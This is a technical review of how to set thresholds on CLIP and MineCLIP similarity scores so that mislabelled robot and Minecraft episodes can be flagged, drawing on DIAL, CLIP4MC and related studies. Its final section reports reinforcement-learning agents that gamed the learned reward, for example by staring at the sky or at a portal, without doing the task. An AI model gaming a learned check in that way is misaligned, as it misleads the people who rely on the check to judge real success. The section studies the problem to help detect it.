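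A threshold of 0.17 would miss about 97% of mismatches in an apartment. Maggio and Carlone also scored about 28,000 mismatches between texts and crops from camera images of an apartment, and these averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of only 0.015. Robot recordings resemble the apartment images more than they resemble COCO, since every frame shows the same few rooms and objects, so mismatched descriptions will probably score far higher on them than on web photographs.

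Fine-tuning can completely change the scale of similarity scores. *AI-Powered Flare Combustion Efficiency Estimation* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on images of industrial gas flares and then discarded every pair scoring below 0.9, a cut-off that would reject practically all of COCO under the original model. No cosine score can guarantee that the remaining pairs are consistent, although the study claims that they are guaranteed to be. If the filter runs on the pairs used for fine-tuning, the model has already learned to give them high scores, including those with wrong captions. An auditor who fine-tunes a model should score episodes held out of training.

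*MultiHaystack* (2026), a benchmark for searching images, videos and documents, based its filter's range on measured scores. True pairs averaged about 0.74, and the filter kept candidates scoring between 0.64 and 0.84. Measuring scores before choosing a range is sensible, but the accompanying plot is weak evidence that this range separates true pairs from false ones. The plot compares CLIP scores for true pairs with a different model's scores for distractors, and the two scales may not be comparable.

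### Scoring the description against alternatives

A common remedy is to ask how well the stored description scores *relative to other sentences* for the same episode. If $s_d$ is the episode's cosine with description $d$, the softmax function turns the cosines into probabilities:

$$P(d)=\frac{\exp(s_d/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

The sum runs over the stored description and all the alternative descriptions. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The dimmer lighting in the example would therefore not affect the probabilities, as long as it lowered all the scores equally.

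But the auditor now has to choose a temperature, which determines how much weight small differences in cosine similarity get, as it does in CLIP's training. With a 50% threshold, the auditor would accept the true description of the mug at $\tau=0.01$, where it gets 66%, but flag it at $\tau=0.07$, where it gets 33%. The temperature can also change which of two *episodes* looks more suspect, and so affect the AUROC as well as the threshold, although it never changes the order of descriptions within an episode.

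#### Which alternatives, and how many?

The probabilities also depend on the other sentences. At $\tau=0.01$, the four cosines above lead to very different results with different lists:

- If "Open the microwave" is the only alternative, the true description gets 99.8%. The test is so easy that "Take the red mug out of the sink" would get 99.3%.
- If the list also includes the paraphrase "Place the red mug in the sink", with a cosine of 0.27, the true description drops from 66% to 40%.
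- If the list includes 100 more unrelated sentences that each score 0.21, it drops from 66% to 57%. At $\tau=0.07$ the same 100 sentences reduce it from 33% to 2%.

Paraphrases are the most awkward alternatives to include, because one correct description takes probability from another. Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases helps, but it favours meanings that have more phrasings on the list. It is cleaner to use only alternatives that would be false if the stored description were true. Someone who knows the tasks should choose them, because a program that removes sentences with similar embeddings might also remove "Take the red mug out of the sink". That alternative is the most worth testing, and it shares most of its words with the true description.

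A softmax also cannot reject every description on the list. Suppose the arm never moves, and the four descriptions score 0.15, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. At $\tau=0.01$ the top description gets 93% of the probability, although its cosine is far below all four scores in the mug example. An auditor can guard against this by adding a description such as "The robot arm does nothing", or by flagging episodes whose raw cosine is unusually low for that description.

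Another option is to threshold the difference between the stored description's score and the best alternative's. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) uses such a margin to decide which parts of a 3D scene match a requested word. It compares the word with a fixed bank of reference words and uses one threshold for all scenes and words in a dataset. The margin needs no temperature, and adding 100 weak alternatives doesn't change it, since only the strongest counts. But a paraphrase among the alternatives still brings the margin of a correct description close to zero.

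### Two rules from Minecraft

Before these calibration studies, people training game agents had used much simpler rules. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, trained DECKARD, an agent that collects materials and crafts tools in Minecraft. Part of its reward came from MineCLIP, the model trained on narrated Minecraft videos:

$$r=0.005\times\max(0,\ m-21),$$

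where $m$ is the average MineCLIP score over 50 steps. The agent received this reward only when the score reached a new maximum for the episode. A score of 21 can't be a cosine. CLIP models usually divide the cosine by the temperature, so with $\tau=0.01$ it would correspond to a cosine of 0.21.

The offset of 21 is a hand-set threshold, and an average similarity score at or below it earns the agent nothing. Averaging dilutes brief events here too, so ten steps at 25 and forty at 20 average exactly 21 and earn no reward. Nottingham and colleagues could use a rough threshold because an average of 25 earns the agent only 0.02, while adding the target item to its inventory, which the game reports directly, earns it 1. A badly chosen offset may slow learning, but the agent still finds out whether it succeeded. An auditor who copied the offset would have no such signal to correct the resulting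 errors.

Fan and colleagues, who built MineCLIP, had used a softmax. For the task "shear a sheep", the alternatives could include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". They then subtracted the probability that guessing would give and set negative results to zero:

$$r=\max\left(P(d)-\frac1N,\ 0\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences, including the goal. The subtraction made an enormous difference to training. With the plain probability as the reward, the success rates given earlier for milking and hunting a cow, 64.5% and 83.5%, fell to 8.6% and 0%.

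A threshold of $1/N$ is lenient for checking labels. With four sentences it is 25%, and at $\tau=0.07$ both "Put the red mug in the sink" and "Take the red mug out of the sink" score above it. With 100 sentences it falls to 1%. The agent's improvement from subtracting $1/N$ doesn't show that the threshold suits labels, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking of episodes above $1/N$. The improvement must come from how the agent responds to small rewards that it would otherwise collect at every step.

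### Google DeepMind's adjustable cut-off

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, treated the threshold as a free parameter. They used CLIP models without fine-tuning and gave an agent a reward of 1 if the softmax probability of its goal exceeded a value $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The softmax compared the goal with alternatives chosen at random from the other goals that an agent can achieve in the same environment. They kept these alternatives fixed throughout training because a new selection could have changed the reward for the same image. For the same reason, an auditor should use one list of alternatives for the whole dataset, or at least for every episode with the same description.

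One of Baumli and colleagues' environments was Playhouse, a simulated home seen from the agent's first-person view. The agent has to find an object, lift it, or place it near another object. To test the reward without training an agent, they applied it to a fixed set of Playhouse recordings and compared the result with the simulator's own record of success. They varied the threshold $\beta$ and plotted precision against recall for models with between 200 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models had better curves, and agents trained with them also achieved more goals according to the simulator.

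The curves measure a success test, with achieved goals as the positive class, so they can't be read as the precision and recall of a label check. They do show that changing $\beta$ moves a detector along its curve, whereas a better model improves the whole curve. Size may not be the only reason for the improvement, since the models used two kinds of image encoder. An auditor who finds no acceptable point on a detector's curve needs a different model or a different way of scoring.

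Baumli and colleagues also tested wording, using AndroidEnv, an emulated phone on which the agent has to open a named app. They trained agents with four versions of the goal sentence:

- "Open [app]"
- "Open the [app] app"
- "Screenshot of [app]"
- "Screenshot of [app] on Android"

More descriptive and specific wording led to better agents. Baumli and colleagues suspect that action verbs such as "open" help little because CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe what a picture shows. This matters for robot data, where most descriptions are commands. An auditor can't change what the stored description means, but can rewrite "put the red mug in the sink" as "a photo of a red mug in a sink" before scoring it. The alternative descriptions need the same rewriting, or the comparison will partly measure writing style. Rewriting can also remove the action, as when "take the red mug out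 of the sink" becomes "a photo of a red mug outside a sink".

### DIAL: choosing labels for 80,000 robot episodes

The most informative study of thresholds on real robot data is Xiao et al. (2022), which measured both the accuracy of the labels that passed the threshold and the success of policies trained on them. Their method, DIAL, adds new descriptions to existing episodes, but a label check can run the same similarity calculation on the description an episode already has.

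Their data came from people steering a robot by remote control in an office kitchen. The operators followed 551 fixed commands, such as "place coke can upright", and discarded failed attempts, which left 80,000 episodes. The commands were accurate but plain, and Xiao and colleagues wanted richer ones that mentioned, for example, the can *on the left*. DIAL produced them as follows:

1. People looked at the first and last frames of 2,800 episodes and wrote down how one might command a robot to get from one to the other. Two people described each episode, giving 5,600 pairs.
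2. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs with a contrastive loss, using the network described earlier that combines the two frames into one embedding. Without this step, CLIP's choices were much less accurate.
3. They collected 18,719 candidate descriptions. About half came from the human descriptions, and GPT-3 wrote the rest as variations on the 551 commands. The prompt encouraged it to invent details, on the assumption that CLIP would filter out the false ones.
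4. They computed the cosine of every episode with every candidate and selected descriptions by one of two rules.

The *top-k* rule keeps the $k$ best descriptions for each episode, even if they are all poor. The *min-p* rule applies a softmax over all 18,719 candidates and keeps every description with a probability of at least $p$. An episode can receive at most $1/p$ new descriptions and may receive none.

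People judged the accuracy of the 20 best descriptions for each of 50 episodes. Xiao and colleagues also trained a policy on each set of new labels together with the original data, and tested it with instructions that were not in any of the training sets.

| Rule | New labels | Accurate labels | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Top 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
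| Top 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| $p\ge0.1$ | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| $p\ge0.2$ | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| $p\ge0.3$ | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Label accuracy rises only modestly with the threshold. Even at $p\ge0.3$, which discards most of the candidates that pass at 0.1, about a quarter of the labels are false. The description that CLIP ranked first among all 18,719 was correct in 68% of the episodes, but with only 50 episodes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 79%.

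A policy trained only on the original data succeeded in 42.5% of trials, so the loosest setting of each rule, top 10 and $p\ge0.1$, did not help and may have done harm. The best result came at $p\ge0.2$, but each policy had only about 80 trials, so the difference between 60.0% and 56.3% is only three trials, which is weak evidence for which of the stricter thresholds is better. The top-1 labels were about as accurate as those at $p\ge0.2$, but the policy trained on them succeeded ten percentage points less often. Label accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the results, although this gap could also be due to chance.

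#### Why DIAL's threshold would not work as a label check

At $p\ge0.3$, only 17,013 labels passed for 80,000 episodes, so at least 79% of the episodes had no candidate description that reached 0.3. Suppose every stored description were correct and on the candidate list. An auditor who flagged descriptions scoring below 0.3 would still flag at least 79% of the dataset. A threshold like this is useful for picking a few good labels out of thousands, but a score below it is no evidence that a description is false.

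An important reason that a correct sentence can get a low probability is that similar candidates split the probability between them. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an episode recorded under the command "place green can in white bowl". The nearly identical candidate "place green can into the plastic white bowl" came fourth, behind other sentences about picking up a green can and putting it somewhere, one of which was false. Its probability was 7%, so even the threshold of 0.1 would have excluded it.

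Writing style may also affect the scores. About half the candidates came from GPT-3, but people wrote 86.3% of the distinct descriptions that CLIP selected. Xiao and colleagues note that they fine-tuned CLIP only on human descriptions, which could have biased it toward that style. Another possible cause is that GPT-3 invented details, which made many of its sentences false. If style is part of the explanation, a detector fine-tuned on one group's descriptions would flag too many episodes from another group that writes differently.

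### How the noise rate changes the result

Because precision falls when few labels are wrong, as in the kitchen example earlier, even a well-chosen threshold can produce mostly false alarms. Take a detector with 90% recall that wrongly flags 10% of correct episodes, and run it on 10,000 episodes:

| | 30% noise | 3% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled episodes | 3,000 | 300 |
| Mislabelled and flagged | 2,700 | 270 |
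| Correct but flagged | 700 | 970 |
| Precision | 79% | 22% |
| Noise among unflagged episodes | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In general, with a noise rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{R\pi}{R\pi+F(1-\pi)}.$$

The detector's false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.7% to reach 79% precision at 3% noise with the same recall. A threshold that works well on a test set with many artificial errors can therefore have low precision on a real dataset. Holk and colleagues set the thresholds of the score-based detectors in their comparison using the known noise rate of 30%, but nobody knows the noise rate of a real dataset. An auditor who flagged the lowest-scoring 30% of a dataset with 3% noise would have a precision of at most 10%, even with a perfect ranking.

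Whether 22% precision is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged episodes. A person reviewing the 1,240 flagged episodes at one minute each would take about 21 hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole dataset, and would find 90% of the errors. Deleting the flagged episodes automatically would remove 970 good episodes along with 270 bad ones.

### Setting the threshold from a hand-checked sample

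The best threshold depends on the model, the pictures and the list of alternatives, so it should be chosen using episodes from the dataset itself. The straightforward approach is to have someone watch a random sample and record which descriptions are wrong, then check how well different thresholds would have separated the wrong descriptions from the correct ones. The person should not see the scores while judging, because a low score might make an ambiguous episode look wrong.

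A small random sample is good for measuring false alarms but poor for measuring recall. If 3% of labels are wrong, a sample of 200 episodes contains about six mislabelled ones. If the detector catches five of the six, its estimated recall is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. The same sample contains about 194 correctly labelled episodes, which is enough to estimate how often the detector would flag a correct label.

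The threshold can be chosen from the correct episodes alone. Suppose 99 hand-checked correct episodes are sorted by score and the threshold is set at the fifth lowest. A new correct episode is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the enlarged ranking, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. This holds whatever the distribution of scores, provided the new episode comes from the same population as the 99. The 5% is an average over possible samples, so the false-alarm rate with any one sample may be somewhat higher or lower. Lower target rates require more hand-checked episodes. A rate of 0.7%, for example, takes more than 140 correct episodes, with the threshold at the lowest score.

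This kind of reasoning belongs to a family of methods called conformal prediction. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) applies a related method to CLIPScore, a measure of how well a caption fits an image. CLIPScore is the CLIP cosine multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero, so Koala's cut-off of 0.26 would be a CLIPScore of 0.65. Multiplying by 2.5 makes the numbers easier to read but does not make them comparable across datasets.

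The threshold limits false alarms, but the auditor still has to measure how many errors the detector finds. An auditor can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the flagged episodes. If 22 of 100 are mislabelled, the precision is probably between 15% and 31%. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed errors are scattered among thousands of unflagged episodes. In the example with 3% noise, 30 mislabelled episodes remain among 8,760 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 200 would contain none about half the time. Finding none would rule out only a rate above about 1.5%, or roughly 130 missed errors, so the recall could still be as low as 67%. Checking extra episodes just above the threshold will usually find more of the missed errors, but the auditor must then weight the results to account for how heavily each range of scores was sampled.

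Swapping descriptions between episodes is a quick way to create more errors for the test, but like the random mismatches discussed earlier, these swaps will probably be easier to detect than real mistakes. Swapping only between similar tasks, such as opening and closing the same drawer, gives a more cautious estimate.

#### Turning a score into a probability

With enough checked episodes, both correctly labelled and mislabelled, an auditor can estimate the probability that a label is wrong. Maggio and Carlone use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of a match from how common a score is among matches, how common it is among mismatches, and how common matches are overall. The last is the *prior*, which in a label check is one minus the noise rate.

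Both curves in the formula need to come from the dataset being audited. With the COCO curves and equal priors, a pair that scores 0.20 has a 96% probability of being a match, but in the apartment 0.20 is the average score of a mismatch. Changing the prior doesn't fix this, because even if only 5% of pairs matched, the COCO curves would still give a pair with that score a 56% probability of being a match.

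Maggio and Carlone also combine several views of an object by updating the probability after each one, which assumes that the noise in different views is independent. Consecutive frames of an episode are nearly identical, so their noise is far from independent. If each of 32 frames alone would double the odds of a match, treating them as independent would multiply the odds by about four billion. It is safer to reduce the episode to one score, then convert that score into a probability.

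#### One threshold or one per task?

Some descriptions score higher than others with every episode, perhaps because they name objects that CLIP recognises easily. Suppose correct episodes of "put the red mug in the sink" score between 0.26 and 0.30, and correct episodes of "wipe the counter" score between 0.20 and 0.24. A single threshold of 0.25 would flag every correct "wipe the counter" episode and accept a mislabelled mug episode that scores 0.255. Setting a separate threshold for each description avoids both errors.

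Setting a separate threshold for each command can require too much checking. Xiao and colleagues had 551 commands, so checking 99 correct episodes for each would mean watching more than 54,000 of their 80,000 episodes. But their commands fall into seven types, such as opening or closing drawers and moving one object near another. Setting one threshold per type would require checking about 700 episodes, but would ignore differences between objects.

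Correcting each description's baseline automatically needs less checking. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* averages a word's 1,000 highest scores in a scene and subtracts half that average from each of the word's scores. For episodes, the equivalent would be to average a description's highest scores across the dataset and subtract half that average from each of its scores. Suppose an episode scores 0.27 with its stored description and 0.28 with an alternative, and the two descriptions' highest scores average 0.28 and 0.32 respectively. The corrected scores are 0.13 and 0.12, so the stored description now ranks first. The correction doesn't change how episodes rank for a single description, but it can improve comparisons between descriptions, which would strengthen the case for a single threshold. Its value for agent episodes is untested, and datasets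 with only a few hundred episodes per task would need to average fewer than 1,000 scores.

Flagging a fixed share of each task, such as the lowest-scoring 5% of episodes, is unreliable because error rates differ between tasks. In a task with no errors, every flagged episode is a false alarm, and in a task where one careless annotator got 40% of the labels wrong, at least seven-eighths of the errors go unflagged.

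### The cost of each kind of error

The right threshold also depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose flagged episodes are deleted automatically, deleting a correct episode costs $C_F$, and keeping a mislabelled one costs $C_M$. Deleting an episode is then worthwhile if the probability that it is mislabelled exceeds

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If keeping a mislabelled episode does five times as much damage as losing a good one, the auditor should delete any episode with more than a one-in-six chance of being mislabelled. This rule applies to each episode separately. A group of flagged episodes with 22% precision is above one in six on average, but the episodes just below the similarity threshold are usually less likely to be mislabelled than the rest, and some may not be worth deleting.

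Evidence on which kind of error does more harm comes mainly from reward learning. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that received rewards from similarity scores in three games. The agents' final scores fell further when failed attempts were sometimes rewarded than when successful ones sometimes went unrewarded. They argue on theoretical grounds that an undeserved reward makes the agent overestimate how close it is to the goal, which can loosen the bound on how far its policy falls short of the best one, while a withheld reward leaves that bound unchanged. They therefore recommend a yes-or-no reward instead of the raw cosine.

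The finding seems to favour a strict threshold for label checks, where accepting a mislabelled episode corresponds to giving an undeserved reward, but it may not carry over fully. An agent that discovers an undeserved reward while learning can return to it repeatedly, which multiplies the effect of the error, whereas a policy trained by imitation is trained on each mislabelled episode only as often as it appears in the dataset. In the LIBERO results described earlier, the benefit of filtering ranged from none to large.

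Losing good episodes also does more harm to some tasks than to others. If 380 episodes share an instruction, losing 20 good ones hardly matters, so a strict threshold is reasonable. If a task has only 12 episodes, the same false-alarm rate could remove much of the policy's training data for that task, so a person should check those episodes before anyone deletes them.

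## How well do the scores separate success from failure in games?

The best-known accuracy test of a similarity score on agent episodes used Minecraft. Fan and colleagues published it in 2022 together with MineCLIP, whose scores matched human judgments almost perfectly on four tasks. Results on harder tasks have been much worse, and some agents trained on the score learned to raise it without doing the task.

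### What MineCLIP learned from

MineCLIP's training data came from YouTube videos in which people talk while they play. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 of these videos, 33 years of footage in all, and extracted 640,000 pairs of clips and transcripts:

1. They listed keywords for the creatures, blocks and items in the game.
2. They searched the transcripts for these keywords and kept 640,000 matching passages.
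3. They extended each passage to a random length between 16 and 77 tokens (words or parts of words).
4. They picked a random moment within the passage and cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around it.

Nobody checked whether the words described the picture. If a player says "later we'll need to milk a cow" while chopping wood, training treats the remark and the footage as a match. The keywords also named objects rather than actions, so a passage had to mention an object such as a cow, but not what anyone did with it. This may be one reason the score seems to respond more to objects than to actions.

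Agent episodes also look different from the training clips. MineCLIP was trained on clips of 16 frames spread over 8 to 16 seconds, but it scores an agent on the latest 16 frames. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so if the agent records a frame at every step, those frames cover less than a second. An auditor with complete recordings could try spacing the frames half a second to a second apart, as in training. Fan and colleagues also noticed that their agents swung the camera far more abruptly than human players do. This made the score much less reliable, so they added a penalty for erratic actions.

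### The test on four tasks

Fan and colleagues asked people to collect 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each of four tasks that are hard to grade automatically: finding a Nether portal (a gateway to another world), finding an ocean, digging a hole, and laying carpet in a house. They averaged MineCLIP's score over each episode and counted the episode as a success if the average exceeded a threshold. The table gives the F1 scores, multiplied by 100, with successes as the positive class.

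| Model | Nether portal | Ocean | Hole | Carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP with attention | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| MineCLIP with averaging | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Unmodified CLIP | 48.7 | 98.4 | 80.6 | 54.1 |

Even the lowest MineCLIP result, 97.4, corresponds to only about five mistakes in 200 episodes. A detector that called every episode a success would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, and so an F1 of 66.7. CLIP scored below that on the portal and carpet tasks. Fan and colleagues suggest that it did better on oceans and holes because these have similar textures in the game and in real life. That could also explain its low portal result, since Nether portals have no real-life counterpart.

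CLIP may have ranked the episodes well despite its low F1 scores. A detector that approved about a third of the successes and none of the failures would also have an F1 of about 50. Its threshold would be too high, but its ranking could still be excellent. An AUROC would show how good CLIP's ranking was, but Fan and colleagues report only F1.

#### How they chose the threshold

Fan and colleagues set each task's threshold from the test episodes themselves. They used K-means clustering to divide the task's 200 average scores into two groups, so that each score was closer to its own group's mean than to the other group's. They then put the threshold halfway between the two means.

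K-means does not use the human labels, but it benefits from the equal numbers of successes and failures. Suppose mislabelled episodes score three standard deviations lower on average than correct ones, and both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. With equal numbers of each, the threshold lands midway between the two averages, so the detector catches 93% of the mislabelled episodes and wrongly flags 7% of the correct ones. If only 3% of the episodes are mislabelled, K-means mostly splits the correct episodes in two, and the detector wrongly flags about 42% of them. The procedure is therefore unsuitable for auditing a realistic dataset, even if the score itself is good.

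#### Five harder tasks

In an appendix, Fan and colleagues tested more complex activities on YouTube footage, with 50 video segments for each. The F1 scores were lower and much more varied:

| Model | Farm | Fence | House | Minecart | Swimming pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP with attention | 78.7 | 91.4 | 63.7 | 95.9 | 85.0 |
| MineCLIP with averaging | 73.4 | 83.1 | 37.4 | 96.9 | 94.7 |
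| Unmodified CLIP | 62.5 | 24.5 | 52.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 |

The minecart task was to ride a minecart, and the other tasks were to build the thing named. This could explain the difference, because riding a minecart looks much the same from start to finish, whereas a half-built house may look like a wall, a floor or a pile of planks. Fan and colleagues compared these segments with "a negative set" but do not give its size or contents, so readers cannot work out what a detector with no skill would have scored. The footage also came from human players on the website that supplied MineCLIP's training data, so agents' recordings may be harder to classify.

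### Why this says little about wrong descriptions

Success in each of the four tasks in the main test leaves something conspicuous on the screen. When an agent finds an ocean, the screen shows a lot of water, whereas a failed episode probably shows grass or trees, so MineCLIP could separate the two just by recognising water. Fan and colleagues don't describe the failed episodes, so it is unclear how many were near misses, such as an agent that walked up to a portal but never went through it.

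The failed episodes also cover only one kind of labelling error, a failure described as a success. They don't include descriptions that name the wrong object or the wrong action. If an agent kills a cow with a sword and the stored description is "milk a cow", the cow fills the screen either way, so the score can reveal the error only if it depends on what the agent does to the cow. Episodes of digging a hole don't test this.

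The animal tasks in the same paper would allow a better test. Fan and colleagues placed cows, sheep and pigs near the agent and counted an episode as a failure if the agent acted on the wrong animal. The game records whether the agent collected milk, sheared wool or killed an animal. One could score each recording against "milk a cow", "hunt a cow", "shear a sheep" and "hunt a sheep", and measure how often the correct description scored highest. Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP to train agents on these tasks but did not report how accurately its scores separate success from failure on them.

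The MineCLIP researchers also tested trained agents in 27 unfamiliar combinations of weather, lighting and terrain. The success rate for milking a cow stayed at about 64%, while the rate for hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to 55.9%. These rates come from the game's own record of success, so they measure how well the agents' policies performed. They don't show whether MineCLIP can still recognise success in the rain or at night.

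### Later tests on Minecraft and other games

Zheng, Lin and colleagues gave MineCLIP a harder test in *MCU* (2023; current version 2025), a collection of Minecraft tasks. They recorded 500 episodes of people and agents doing 60 tasks, and asked 20 expert players to pick the better of two recordings of the same task. The players had a clear preference in 236 pairs, and MineCLIP had to predict which recording they preferred. Its F1 scores were 73 for mining, 45 for building, 44 for crafting, 11 for survival and 0 for exploration, and averaged 34.6.

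Picking at random would give an F1 of about 50 if the positive class made up half the pairs. A vision-language judge based on GPT-4o averaged 84.0, so the task was possible. But Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of pairs in each category, so the zero for exploration could be based on very few pairs. The test also measures the quality of attempts, and both recordings in a pair may show a success. A label check should then accept both and doesn't need to score the better one higher.

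*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared single images instead of recordings. It used 100 pairs for each of four Minecraft tasks. In half of the pairs, the second image was closer to the goal than the first.

| Task | MineCLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 45% | 50% |
| Milk a cow | 56% | 62% |
| Shear a sheep | 55% | 64% |
| Hunt a cow | 39% | 59% |

With 100 pairs, a model that guesses will usually get between 40% and 60% right, so MineCLIP shows no sign of ability here and CLIP shows a little. The test is somewhat unfair to both models because in some of the remaining pairs, neither image was closer to the goal. Two similarity scores are almost never exactly equal, so comparing them would often find an improvement where none existed. MineCLIP also expects 16 frames, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they gave it a single image. Still, these results are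 not encouraging for an auditor who hopes to detect a failed attempt by comparing the last frame with an earlier one.

*CrafterDojo* (2025) tested retrieval in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Retrieval means finding the caption that belongs to a video, or the video that belongs to a caption, among many candidates. MineCLIP ranked the correct match in its top ten 28% of the time, and CLIP4Clip, trained on general web video, did so 20% of the time. A model trained on Crafter itself reached 96%. Retrieval is closer to label checking than any of the Minecraft tests, because the true caption has to score higher than false ones. But most of those false captions are probably easy to reject, and the true caption can rank in the top ten even if nine false ones score higher.

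*ARM-FM* (2025) used CLIP's similarity score to train agents in MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which a red triangle moves around a grid of coloured squares. The agents made no progress on any task, even with Rocamonde and colleagues' goal-baseline correction. CLIP may be unable to tell from the picture whether "the agent (red triangle) has opened the door", or the agents may not have reached the door often enough to learn from it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

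None of these game studies deliberately attached wrong descriptions to episodes and counted how many the score detected. We therefore don't know how accurately similarity scores detect wrong objects and actions in game data.

### CLIP4MC: making the score follow progress

In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) attributed some of MineCLIP's weaknesses to its training data, in which many transcripts were unrelated to their clips. They also found that MineCLIP gave similarly high scores whenever the target creature was on the screen, whatever the agent was doing. Their own model, CLIP4MC, keeps MineCLIP's architecture but changes the data and the training.

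To clean the data, they transcribed the videos again with better speech recognition and cut each clip at scene changes. From 1.28 million pairs, they kept the better half, judged mainly by how large the creature or object named in the transcript appeared on screen. A modified version of MineCLIP measured this size, so MineCLIP's mistakes could affect which pairs they kept.

The change to the training rests on an assumption: the larger the target looks, the closer the agent is to completing the task. Jiang and colleagues wanted clips with a small, distant target to score lower. Giving these clips less weight in training did not work, because the model still learned to separate matches from mismatches. They therefore mixed up some of the pairs on purpose. With a certain probability, the training swaps the correct clip for a random one from the same batch, so that the model learns to match the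 text with the wrong clip. The probability is

$$P_{\text{swap}}=0.5\times\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{A}{0.02}\right),$$

where $A$ is the share of the image that the target covers. A cow that covers 2% of the image or more is never swapped out. At 1% the probability is 25%, and it approaches 50% as the cow shrinks to nothing.

Jiang and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks with three versions of the score, adding a large reward from the game whenever an agent really succeeded. The table shows the agents' success rates.

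| Task | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP, cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Fight a spider | 82.7% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4% | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

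The improvement is clearest in hunting, where the agent has to keep chasing an animal that runs away. The results improve for all four animals, but the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because each figure averages only four training runs and some of the hunting results have standard errors above ten percentage points.

A policy's success rate depends on much more than the score used to train it. Agents trained with MineCLIP sheared a sheep in 73% of episodes in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 12% in Fan and colleagues' and 20% in Chen and colleagues'. The three teams used different learning methods, and Chen and colleagues gave their agents no reward from the game for succeeding. All three used the same score, so most of this spread must come from the training.

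CLIP4MC's change could even harm a label check. In 5,000 steps of cow hunting, its score had a correlation of 0.81 with the log-scaled size of the cow on the screen, compared with 0.62 for the released MineCLIP. This helps a learning agent because the score tends to rise as the agent approaches the cow. An auditor, however, wants the same verdict on "hunt a cow" whether the agent killed the cow at arm's length or shot it from a distance, and CLIP4MC will tend to score the distant kill lower. It would also give a high score to a close-up of a cow that the agent only stood beside.

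Jiang and colleagues' retrieval test supports the same conclusion. Selecting clips by target size produced slightly better cow-milking agents (84.4% against 80.7% without it) but made the model slightly worse at matching clips with transcripts. The correct transcript ranked in the top ten of 4,096 for 35.3% of clips with the size filter and 37.9% without it. The retrieval result is more relevant to choosing a model for label checking, since matching the right words to a video is closer to that task.

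### Agents that learn to fool the score

When Jiang and colleagues trained agents to hunt chickens with the released MineCLIP as a guide, the agents never killed a chicken and tended to keep looking at the sky. The researchers infer that MineCLIP gave the sky a high score for "hunt a chicken", and they suspect that mismatched transcripts in MineCLIP's training data caused this.

Fan and colleagues had run into a milder version of the problem. When they used MineCLIP's probability directly as the reward for finding a Nether portal, agents could learn to stare at the portal from a distance without approaching it, because every step with the portal in view paid again. They switched to rewarding the *change* in probability, $P_t-P_{t-1}$. Over an episode these rewards add up to

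$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(P_t-P_{t-1})=P_T-P_0,$$

so looking at the portal for longer earns nothing extra. This removed the incentive to stare, but it left MineCLIP's opinion of the picture unchanged. An auditor who averages the score over an episode would still give a high mark to an agent that stood and stared.

#### Why the score stops being a useful check

Suppose MineCLIP mislabels 5% of the failed attempts in a set of human recordings as successes, and these are the attempts in which the player happened to look at the sky. Its recall for failures is then 95%. An agent trained to raise the score may end up looking at the sky in every episode. MineCLIP would then mislabel all of the agent's failures as successes, and its recall would fall to zero even though the model and threshold haven't changed.

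Accuracy measured on one population of episodes doesn't carry over to an agent trained on the score. Training on MineCLIP rewards an agent for exploiting the model's mistakes, an incentive that human players and agents trained on other rewards don't have. A high MineCLIP score is therefore weak evidence that an agent trained on MineCLIP did what the description states.

Fan and colleagues report that their agents succeeded at digging a hole in 91.6% of episodes and at laying carpet in 97.6%. The attention version of MineCLIP decided which episodes were successes, and it had also supplied the only reward for these tasks during training. Its near-perfect F1 in the test with human judges doesn't guarantee that these success rates are right, unless the failed episodes in that test included the kinds of failure that an agent learns when trained to maximize the score.

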